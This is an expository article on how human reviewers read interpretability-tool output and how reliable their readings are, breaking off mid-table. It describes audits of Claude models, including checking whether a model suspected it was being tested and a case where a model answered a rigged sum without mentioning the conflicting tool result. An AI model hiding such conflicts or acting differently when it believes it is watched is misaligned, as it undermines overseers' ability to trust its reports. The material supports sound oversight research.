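# Training human reviewers to read the output of interpretability and model-analysis tools

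## What reviewers read and what counts as a correct reading

Interpretability tools display or test what happens inside an AI model. Their output may be a list of text excerpts, a coloured grid, a network diagram or a paragraph of English. Usually a person, the reviewer, has to read this output and draw a conclusion about the model from it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for lay readers, that such tools "don't speak for themselves".

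Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *PatchLens* that most of the tools assume a reviewer who does research on AI models. Safety teams inside AI companies also read the output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic's staff used one such tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's output led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The team used that reading to decide which data to suspect. Outside auditors and oversight staff face different decisions, such as whether to accept a developer's safety claim or whether a system meets a legal duty to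 be explainable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that unstable results can give such people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

Reviewers need a few facts about language models to follow any of the displays. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct). It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using the lists at that position and earlier ones. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. It computes a prediction at every position, not only the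 last, which confused the novices Lincroft and colleagues observed.

### What each tool displays and leaves out

Human readers cannot interpret the raw numbers of an activation. One way to make them readable is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. A feature is a direction in the activations that is meant to correspond to one concept. Training does not label the features, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for, using a page called a feature dashboard. The dashboard shows the inputs that activate the feature, how strongly they activate it, and which outputs the feature promotes, but designs vary. An interface in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows the top-activating texts beside a histogram of activation strengths and a list of related features. The dashboards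 in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) show only the 15 contexts that activate the feature most strongly, each 16 tokens long.

A page of that second design leaves out the weaker activations and every text that did not activate the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this omission by having a language model write feature labels from different samples of examples. Labels written from the examples with the strongest activations were concise and specific, but they predicted the weaker activations badly. Sampling from the whole range of activations sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

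The logit lens works without features. A model normally converts an activation into word predictions only after its last layer, and the logit lens applies the same conversion at every earlier layer. The reviewer sees a grid of positions and layers, with the likeliest word in each cell. Words that rank high in a middle layer may no longer do so by the last layer, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, one novice, a philosophy student, typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several layers before the model's final prediction, "co", presumably for "copilot". A reviewer can conclude from the grid that "steward" was readable at those layers, but not that a stereotype played any part in producing the answer.

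Activation patching tests that second kind of claim by changing the model's state and recording what happens. The tester runs a source prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris") and a target prompt ("The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome"), then repeats the target prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the source run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to account for the difference between the two answers. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower", yet moving that activation into a similar Colosseum prompt changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A reviewer who had read only the top word in the cell would have guessed the effect wrong. A single patch covers one pair of prompts at one layer and position, so researchers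 test many of each before they generalise.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Most importantly, the graph describes a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for parts of the real model and only approximate them. This is easy to forget when looking at the diagram. In the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, the graph contains features, input tokens, candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the replacement components fail to reproduce. A full graph is far too large to read, so software prunes it to a threshold that the analyst sets. The pruned graph still covers only one prompt. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

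Saliency maps are older and more widespread. They colour the parts of an input according to how much each supposedly contributed to the output. They don't show how the model combined those parts, and some barely depend on the model. Lincroft and colleagues cite tests in which maps often looked similar whether or not the model had learned anything.

The newest kind of output is the easiest to read, which is part of what makes it difficult to review. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder pairs two language models: one describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored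 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match. But the reward doesn't require the English to be true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such false statements were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the goal itself is flawed, because a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. A result by Chalnev, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fits this argument. Descriptions from a closely related tool could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple classifiers trained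 directly on the activations sorted them better than the tool. The argument implies that a good reconstruction score is no evidence for any particular sentence, though the descriptions can still be useful, as the Russian-answers case shows.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle can omit a concept that is present in an activation and that a simple classifier can detect there. Oracles also don't indicate how sure the reader should be of their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of supplying a measure of confidence, on a task where the oracle had to recover a secret word trained into a model. Having the oracle score each possible answer separated right answers from wrong ones best,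 but this method works only when the auditor can list the possible answers in advance.

### A constructed example

Suppose a reviewer opens the dashboard of a feature whose strength runs from 0 to 10. This invented example combines faults that the studies above describe. The fifteen strongest excerpts all come from contracts (leases, software licences and an employment agreement), but the highlighted token in each is the number that opens a clause, such as "4.2" or "(b)". A reviewer who attends to the topic of the excerpts will miss this and may choose the obvious label, "legal contracts".

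The middle of the range, from about 3 to 6, contains the steps of a recipe, a committee agenda and instructions for assembling a bookcase. The feature may respond to contracts, with some noise lower in the range, or it may respond to any numbered list, and most strongly to contracts because their numbering is so dense. Collecting more contracts will not show which reading is correct, since most contracts contain both legal language and numbering.

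The reviewer can test whether the feature responds to contracts or to numbered lists by editing the text. If it responds to contracts, deleting the clause numbers from a lease and leaving every other word alone should hardly change its strength, but here the strength drops from 9 to nearly 0. Numbering the steps of a recipe that had been written as a paragraph raises it from 0 to 5. These edits show what activates the feature. To find out what the feature does, the reviewer holds it at 8 while the model continues a plain paragraph about gardening, and the model starts writing "1.", "2.", "3." with no legal language. This last test is worth doing because what activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model produce. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fit the inputs that activated it.

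A correct reading of the invented feature is therefore "numbered lists, most strongly the clause numbers of contracts; promotes further list items, on the one prompt tested". An auditor who mistook the feature for a contract detector would flag numbered recipes and miss a contract written in unnumbered prose.

The longer reading is correct because it predicts cases the reviewer has not yet seen. Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into a score that rates a label by how well it helps a judge tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They tested each label on 100 texts of each kind, taking ten activating texts from each tenth of the strength range. The label "legal contracts" would do very well on a test made only of the strongest examples but badly on theirs. A separate score covers how the model's output changes when someone intervenes on the feature.

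Some readings have no answer key of this kind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to judge whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, they could not observe the suspicion itself, so they checked whether the readings rose and fell as expected, for instance when someone rewrote a test to look more realistic. This is weaker evidence than a hidden answer, so later exercises rely on planted cases, whose correct reading the testers know because they built it in.

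### What a competent reader checks, and in what order

The checks below are listed from least to most effort. This order is based on what the displays omit, not on any trial comparing different orders.

1. Find out what produced the display: which model and layer, which prompt or body of text, whether the picture describes the real model or a replacement, and what rule selected the items shown.
2. Look at exactly where the activation falls, then write down a reading and at least one rival to it.
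3. Read the middle and the bottom of the range, and some texts on which the feature is silent. With generated descriptions, read those for neighbouring tokens as well.
4. Make up inputs on which the rival readings predict different results.
5. If the claim is about what the model uses or what causes its behaviour, intervene.
6. Repeat the analysis with other settings or resampled data, or use a different tool.
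7. State the conclusion for the inputs tested and no others.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two rules of thumb for applying the third step to generated descriptions. Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adapts both rules to sparse autoencoder features.

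Their audit of Opus 4.6 includes a case that shows most of this sequence. The model had to solve a sum whose answer is 491 with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and also contained references to deception. The team noticed that these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and took them as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch. A hasty reader could have reported that the model was planning to deceive. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, which supported the interpretation that it had computed the answer in advance.

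### Errors in the tool and errors in the reader

A reviewer can reach a wrong conclusion because the tool's output is unstable or unfaithful to the model, because the reviewer misperceives reliable output, or because the reviewer concludes more than the method supports. Training can reduce the last two kinds of error. It cannot fix unreliable output, but it can teach reviewers to ask for a second run before they believe the first.

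Work on circuits, the small sets of connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour, shows most clearly how much the output can vary. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of the same data, in three small language models and on three standard tasks. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

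Changing the method could make the results far less consistent. On a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a date with a later year, changing two settings of the search produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). The two circuits failed to match the full model's answers about equally often (19% and 20% of the time). A reviewer would therefore have had no reason to prefer either one on that measure, and a reviewer who saw only one would have had no sign that the other existed.

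Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly, by patching each connection in GPT-2 small on each input, a connection's effect still typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most searches use added more noise. The researchers tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but they acknowledge that their measure counts all connections equally and could hide a stable core of connections.

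Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, looked for such a core in attribution graphs by varying only the pruning thresholds, which the analyst chooses. Across nine settings, the average overlap between two prunings of the same graph was 0.33 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Those figures probably overstate the disagreement between two ordinary analysts, because Parekh deliberately chose settings that prune in opposite directions. The more useful finding is that patching the features joined by connections that survived every setting moved the model's output nearly three times as far as patching the same number of randomly chosen features. Parekh labels connections as core if they appear under every setting, contingent if they appear under at least half, and noise otherwise. A reviewer could use these labels to see which connections deserve an interpretation. Parekh used short factual questions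 and models of one to two billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether the core holds up in larger models or on harder prompts.

A less visible fault of dashboards is that they don't show how often a feature fails to activate on texts like the examples displayed. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with excellent readability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor matches between the new texts and the examples seem unlikely to explain most of the failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of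 real examples.

So about 6% of the readable features in that sample were poor detectors of the concept their examples suggest. That proportion is small, but the sample leaves out rare features and those that depend on longer passages, which could behave better or worse. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The main risk is that a reviewer will take an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may miss many harmful requests even if all its examples fit the label, and a reviewer can't discover this by studying the examples more carefully.

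Some instability arises earlier, when choosing which features to show the reviewer. A natural rule is to pick the features whose removal changes the model's output most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in models affected by massive activations, this rule often selects features that depend on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training, so a second autoencoder trained on the same model might not contain them.

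Readers can also make two kinds of error of their own. In the invented dashboard, a reader who overlooks the highlighted clause numbers makes an error of misperception, because the information was on the page. A reader who sees the numbers and reports that the feature makes the model write lists, without running an intervention, makes an error of overreach. People without special training make both kinds of error with real tools, and either can occur even when the display is perfectly stable.

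A test can separate reviewers' errors from the tool's only if it controls what each reviewer sees. If two reviewers read the same saved graph and disagree about what is in it, at least one of them has misread it or inferred more than it shows, and practice with feedback may help. If each generated a graph at a different threshold, both may have read correctly and disagree only because their graphs differ. When a test lets reviewers produce their own output, its agreement statistics will count these differences as reviewer error.

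## How reviewer reliability is measured and what rating studies have found

Even when all reviewers read the same saved output, "reliable" can mean that they agree with one another, that each gives the same answer when shown the output again a month later, or that their answers match ones the testers know to be correct. Reviewers can agree and be consistent without being accurate. For example, hurried readers of the invented dashboard could all wrongly label it "legal contracts" and repeat the label a month later.

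When two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 outputs, they have made at least 20 errors in 200 answers, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement is therefore worth measuring even without an answer key, because low agreement shows that reviewers are making errors, although high agreement proves little about their accuracy. Testers can also measure consistency over time by repeating items in later sessions, since a reviewer who often contradicts earlier answers cannot be very accurate.

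### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who rarely flag anything will agree on most outputs by luck, because both will usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement the reviewers reached with the agreement they would reach if each kept the same rate of flagging but chose at random which outputs to flag:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

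Suppose two reviewers check 100 outputs for signs of deception. Both flag the same 2, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90, so they agree on 92%. Since each flagged 6%, by chance they would both flag 0.36% and both pass 88.36%, for a chance agreement of 88.7%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (3.3 percentage points) divided by the most that was possible (11.3 points), or about 0.29. If they disagreed on the same number of outputs but each flagged half of them, kappa would be 0.84.

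| | Flags are rare | Flags are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 90 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The kappa of 0.29 reflects a real disagreement, because the second reviewer flagged only two of the six outputs that the first reviewer flagged. That should worry anyone who uses these reviewers to find rare problems, and the 92% agreement doesn't show it. Kappa is also fragile here, since it would rise to 0.42 if one reviewer changed one answer so that the two flagged three outputs in common instead of two.

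*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) reports an audit of automatic detectors that label the traces of AI agents. A trace records what an agent wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. The agents solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator set to return a wrong value 15% of the time. One detector labelled whether the agent had verified a result, and its agreement with human reviewers also had a kappa of 0.29, the worst result of any label in the audit.

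How much disagreement a kappa of 0.29 reflects depends on how common verification was. In a pilot with six models, the detector found a repeated calculation in 30 of 172 traces, or about 17%. If the detector and the human reviewers both applied the label that often, their raw agreement would be about 80%. It would be about 65% if they both applied the label to half the traces, and 92% if they both applied it to 6%, as in the table.

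Rarity is probably only part of the explanation, because the detector counted a verification only when the agent repeated exactly the same calculation. If the calculator returned 29 instead of the correct 30 and the agent continued with 30, the agent had clearly not relied on the tool, but the detector recorded no check. An agent stuck in a loop could repeat a call and be labeled as verifying. A person asked whether the agent had checked its work could reasonably disagree with the detector in both cases. Two human reviewers can disagree in the same way if their instructions don't define the key term.

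Some traces were inconclusive. Another detector checked whether a wrong value had affected later steps, and for one model it reached no conclusion on 56 of 155 calculator faults. A form that offered reviewers only "yes" and "no" would force them to guess in such cases, and kappa would count differing guesses as ordinary disagreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who choose between categories. Krippendorff's alpha does this for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling all the ratings among the items. For the rare flags in the table, alpha is also 0.29. Alpha can count a gap between 4 and 5 on a rating scale as less serious than a gap between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters, and its quadratic version counts a two-point gap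 as four times as serious as a one-point gap.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Only some versions count a rater's general harshness as error, so a report should name the version used. For example, raters might score features from 1 to 5 with a random error variance of 0.5, typically missing by about 0.7 of a point. If the features' true scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their variance is 2 and the intraclass correlation is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. If nearly every feature deserves about a 4, so that the variance of the true scores is only 0.05, the correlation for the same raters falls to 0.09.

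The raters in the second case are no worse than those in the first, and most of their ratings still lie within one point of each other, but the items they rated barely differ. A near-zero intraclass correlation is therefore ambiguous until someone checks how the ratings are spread.

### Hits, false alarms and rare problems

When testers know the right answers, they can measure accuracy directly. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure if problems are rare, because a reviewer who never flags anything is right 99% of the time when 1% of outputs show a problem. Testers therefore need both the hit rate, which is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer flags.

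These rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of output apart and on how willing the reviewer is to flag. A statistic called d-prime isolates the ability to tell them apart:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For a reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, the values are 0.84 and −1.28, so their difference, d-prime, is about 2.1. The measure assumes that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and d-prime is the distance between the average impressions for real problems and for harmless outputs. A value of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the two apart. The formula also assumes that both sets of impressions form bell curves of the same width, which may not hold for a given display.

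When only 1% of outputs have a problem, a reviewer with a d-prime of 2.1 can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the reviewer sees 10,000 outputs and flags 80 of the 100 with the problem, along with 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 7% of those 1,070 flags are right. A stricter reviewer with the same d-prime might flag just 1% of the harmless outputs. About 30% of that reviewer's flags would be right, but the hit rate would drop to 42%. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the effort of a second look. These figures also assume that people search just as carefully when problems are rare, and research on human screeners gives reason to doubt that.

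An agreement figure from a balanced test does not carry over to ordinary work, because kappa depends on how common the problem is. If two reviewers each flag 80% of the outputs that show the problem and 10% of those that don't, and they make their errors independently, their kappa is about 0.49 when half the outputs show the problem and about 0.05 when 1% do.

### Separating weak reviewers from hard items

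A low score can come from a weak reviewer or from a hard set of items. If one reviewer scores 70% on one batch of dashboards and another scores 90% on a different batch, the difference could be due to either. Medical imaging researchers deal with this by having many readers judge the same large set of cases. They can then compare readers to see who does better, and compare cases to see which ones most readers get wrong. The remaining variation in scores combines chance with mismatches between particular reviewers and items, such as when a generally good reviewer cannot follow computer code. To separate the two, testers have to give reviewers some of the same items again.

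The number of items often matters more than the number of people. For a test in which every reviewer judges every item, the uncertainty in the overall average follows from three sources of variation:

variance of the average = (reviewer variance / reviewers) + (item variance / items) + (leftover variance / (reviewers × items))

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points between reviewers, 20 between features because some are harder than others, and 35 for the leftover variation. These values are invented but plausible for right-or-wrong answers. With 16 reviewers and 2 features, the average is uncertain by 15.5 points. Doubling the number of reviewers reduces that only to 14.8 points, whereas testing the original 16 on 20 features reduces it to 5.

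*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 16 people, covering two features. The results can provide some evidence about how people differ on those two features, but very little about features in general.

### What two experienced annotators agreed on

Reviewers can reach high agreement, at least on a narrow question. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated system that describes which inputs activate a sparse autoencoder feature, which outputs the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, if a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely", the system would describe it as linking cats to affectionate language.

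To check the system's own scores, two researchers experienced in interpreting such features rated 40 of its interpretations. Neither saw the system's scores or the other's ratings. They rated the plausibility of the connection from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. They agreed on pass or fail for 37 of the 40 features (92.5%, kappa = 0.826). On the full five-point scale, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841.

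Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to cover low, middle and high scores, which raised kappa. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 57%. If the two annotators passed features at similar rates, each gave the more common verdict about two-thirds of the time. If both had passed 94% of the features, the same 92.5% agreement would have produced a kappa of only 0.34. The sample is also small, so a rough 95% interval around 0.826 runs from 0.64 to nearly 1.

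The same two people agreed much less when they classified the connection as Equivalent (the inputs and outputs share a concept), Shift (the concepts differ but have an identifiable link) or Break (there is no coherent link). They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features, or 70%, with a kappa of 0.576. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who use three labels at the same rates agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these annotators must have used the labels at different rates, and some of their disagreement was therefore systematic. Perhaps one of them needed less evidence to call something a Shift. Discussing borderline cases beforehand might reduce such disagreement, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

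Both annotators judged interpretations the system had already written. That is probably easier than interpreting the raw evidence themselves, and two experts can find the same wrong interpretation plausible. Liu and colleagues report no second round of ratings by the same people, so each annotator's consistency over time is unknown.

### People compared with language-model judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample of its work. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched one annotator's on 95.0% of the 40 features and the other's on 92.5%. On a larger set of 250 features, verdicts from a second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only 80.4% of the time.

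These results don't show that people matched the judge better than another language model did, because the two comparisons used different features. The 40 features spanned the whole range of scores, while the 250 had mostly good interpretations, averaging 4.0 out of 5, so close calls around the pass mark of 4 may have been more common among the 250.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three human annotators with its model judge, GPT-5-mini. The annotators, who were recruited at a university and had high-school-level English, read excerpts that activated a feature and summarised what the excerpts had in common. They then predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate it. Each annotator did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of these predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. However, the correlation between interpretability scores derived from the annotators'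 answers and those derived from the model's averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

The most likely reason for the gap is that most of the predictions were easy. Jin and colleagues print one set of 15 excerpts for a feature that responds to words for round shapes. Nine of the excerpts contain no such words, five mention something round or circular, and only one, about the eleventh "round" of a competition, takes much thought. Anyone who understood the feature could match the model on at least 14 of the 15.

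The features' scores were bunched near the top of the scale. The two kinds of autoencoder in the human study averaged about 0.92 in the main evaluation. With 15 predictions per feature, one changed answer moves a feature's score by about 0.07, so a few changed answers can alter the correlation substantially. The annotator who matched the model most often (97.8%) had a correlation of 0.74, while another who matched it 97.6% of the time had a correlation of 0.86.

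Annotators can also agree with the model and still be wrong. The true activations were available for all 450 predictions, but Jin and colleagues do not report how accurate the annotators were against them. A more demanding test of reviewers would include excerpts that almost fit the description. Liu and colleagues' system tests its own descriptions this way. It writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not, then takes the harmonic mean of its success rates on the two sets. A low score on either set pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a description that covers every true case but wrongly includes 80% of the near misses scores only 0.33.

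In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants described two features of a vision model, then predicted how strongly each part of new images would activate those features. Gemma, a language model from Google, did the same task using captions of the image parts instead of the images. The researchers scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the true activations. People averaged 0.51 on a feature for branches and 0.63 on one for water, while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88.

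Images that were hard for people tended to be hard for Gemma too. The correlation between their scores was 0.62, but the comparison included only 14 images, so the 95% interval is wide. It runs from 0.13 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very close one. The participants also differed widely from one another, especially on the water feature, where their scores had a standard deviation of 0.31.

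Most participants correctly identified the concepts "branches" and "water", but they had more trouble predicting where the features would respond and how strongly. The survey also included six images that did not activate the feature at all. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or almost all of these, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Teaching reviewers to write precise descriptions might therefore help them notice when a concept is absent, but careful people may simply do better at both tasks.

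### Pointing at and naming the features of vision models

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues published by far the largest of these studies, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, in May 2026. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks. Participants had to get at least four of six practice trials right and answer four attention checks correctly, so the results describe attentive people who already understood the task.

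Colin and colleagues first tested a popular older method, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had used in 2023 to compare nine vision models. A participant sees images that activate a unit of the model strongly and images that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing should give 50% accuracy. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones that ranked in the middle by activation, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

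With the models ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, people did clearly better than chance. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right 60.0% of the time over 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, 46 people were right 53.6% of the time over 1,840 trials. The remaining images still let people rule things out. If the images that activate a unit least show corn, the unit is presumably not a corn detector, and the participant can reject a new image of corn without knowing what the unit does detect.

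This advantage differed between the models, which affects how they compare. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score, the order reversed, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible over that baseline, as kappa does, gives almost equal results of 0.58 and 0.57. The control shows convincingly that 50% is the wrong baseline, but not that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

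Participants in the two new tasks no longer chose between images. In both tasks, they saw a synthetic image designed to activate a feature, nine real images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responded in each image. In the task Colin and colleagues call localizability, participants then clicked where the feature should respond in a new image. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

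The score for a click depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the points in the image. The weakest point scores 0, a point with the image's average activation scores 0.5, and the strongest point scores 1. Between these values, the score rises evenly with rank. For example, if the average activation ranks above 70% of the points, a click that ranks above 91% is seven-tenths of the way from the average to the top, so it scores 0.85.

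Random clicking would not quite produce the score of 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance. In this example, the 70% of random clicks that landed below the average would score 0.25 on average and the other 30% would score 0.75, so the overall average would be 0.40. People also don't click at random. Someone who ignored the feature and clicked on the most prominent object might do fairly well whenever the feature responded to that object. Colin and colleagues report no control for this like the one they ran on the older test.

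One study compared six models. Four were newer foundation models, which developers train for general use, and all four scored below ViT-B, an older model of the same size that had learned from labelled images. ViT-B had a median click score of 86 out of 100, while the foundation models ranged from 71 to about 80. ViT-B also ranked above the foundation models on the descriptions that participants wrote.

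The answer keys behind these scores are approximate. When Colin and colleagues computed the correct locations with a different heatmap method, the median scores for the same clicks fell by 6 to 14 points, though ViT-B still scored highest. For the descriptions, they used a separate vision-language model to measure how well each sentence matched the image regions that activated the feature. This tests whether a description is plausible, but they acknowledge that it can't directly establish whether the description is true.

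Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with both measures of the descriptions' quality, with rank correlations of 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for the similarity of different people's descriptions. Colin and colleagues do not specify what they correlated, but they probably used individual features or answers, because the averages for the six models would give 0.26 and −0.20. Participants were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last for clicks and for the similarity of descriptions, and second to last for plausibility.

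A supervisor could not safely use ratings like these to decide which readings need a second look. The ratings also don't test calibration, because they use a five-point scale and are compared with a similarity score. A calibration test would require reviewers to give probabilities, so that testers could check whether, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

### Why the results differ

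The wording of the task affects how often reviewers agree. Liu and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because the same two people judged the same 40 features throughout. Their kappa was 0.826 for a pass-or-fail decision and 0.576 for a three-way classification. The rough 95% interval for the second figure is 0.38 to 0.78, which overlaps with the interval for the first, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For open-ended answers, Colin and colleagues computed similarity scores for pairs of descriptions. These ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across models, but they measure closeness of meaning and are not comparable with kappa.

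The same reviewers can look better or worse depending on the range of scores among the test items and how easy the features are to recognise. In Colin and colleagues' data, models whose features responded to small, well-defined parts of an image had much higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That figure comes from only six models, which also differed in other ways. Still, a test made up of features that respond diffusely could make a competent group look poor. To measure skill, testers need plenty of positive and negative cases, some of them hard. If they want to predict how many flags will be right at work, the test needs the same proportion of positive cases as the work itself.

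Much less is known about the effect of expertise, the factor most relevant to training. Liu and colleagues used interpretability researchers, Jin and colleagues recruited on a campus, and Colin and colleagues tested members of the public after a few minutes of practice. Each group did a different task with different features. The strong agreement among Liu and colleagues' researchers could be due as much to the pass-or-fail question and the spread of items as to their experience. A study of expertise would need to give novices and experienced reviewers the same items with known answers, and enough of them that a few unusual features could not determine the result.

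## How people misread model explanations without special training

Most of the evidence on what untrained readers get wrong dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns older tools, built for models that predict an outcome from a photograph or from a table of data, such as a person's age, education and working hours. These models are much simpler than today's language models, so the results apply to reviewers of language models mainly by analogy. The results are still useful because the testers could plant a fault in the data and know exactly what a careful reader should question.

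### Faults that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they had at work, then built the six most common problems into an exercise for eleven people with machine learning experience. Each participant received a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Six people used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a reader can view each one as a curve. The other five used SHAP, a software package that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

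To create one fault, the researchers replaced the true age of 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 with the average age, 38, as an analyst might to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

| Problem | What participants met | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | A jump in predictions at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
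| The same information entered twice | Two inputs for education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 30-hour bands | 3 of 11 |
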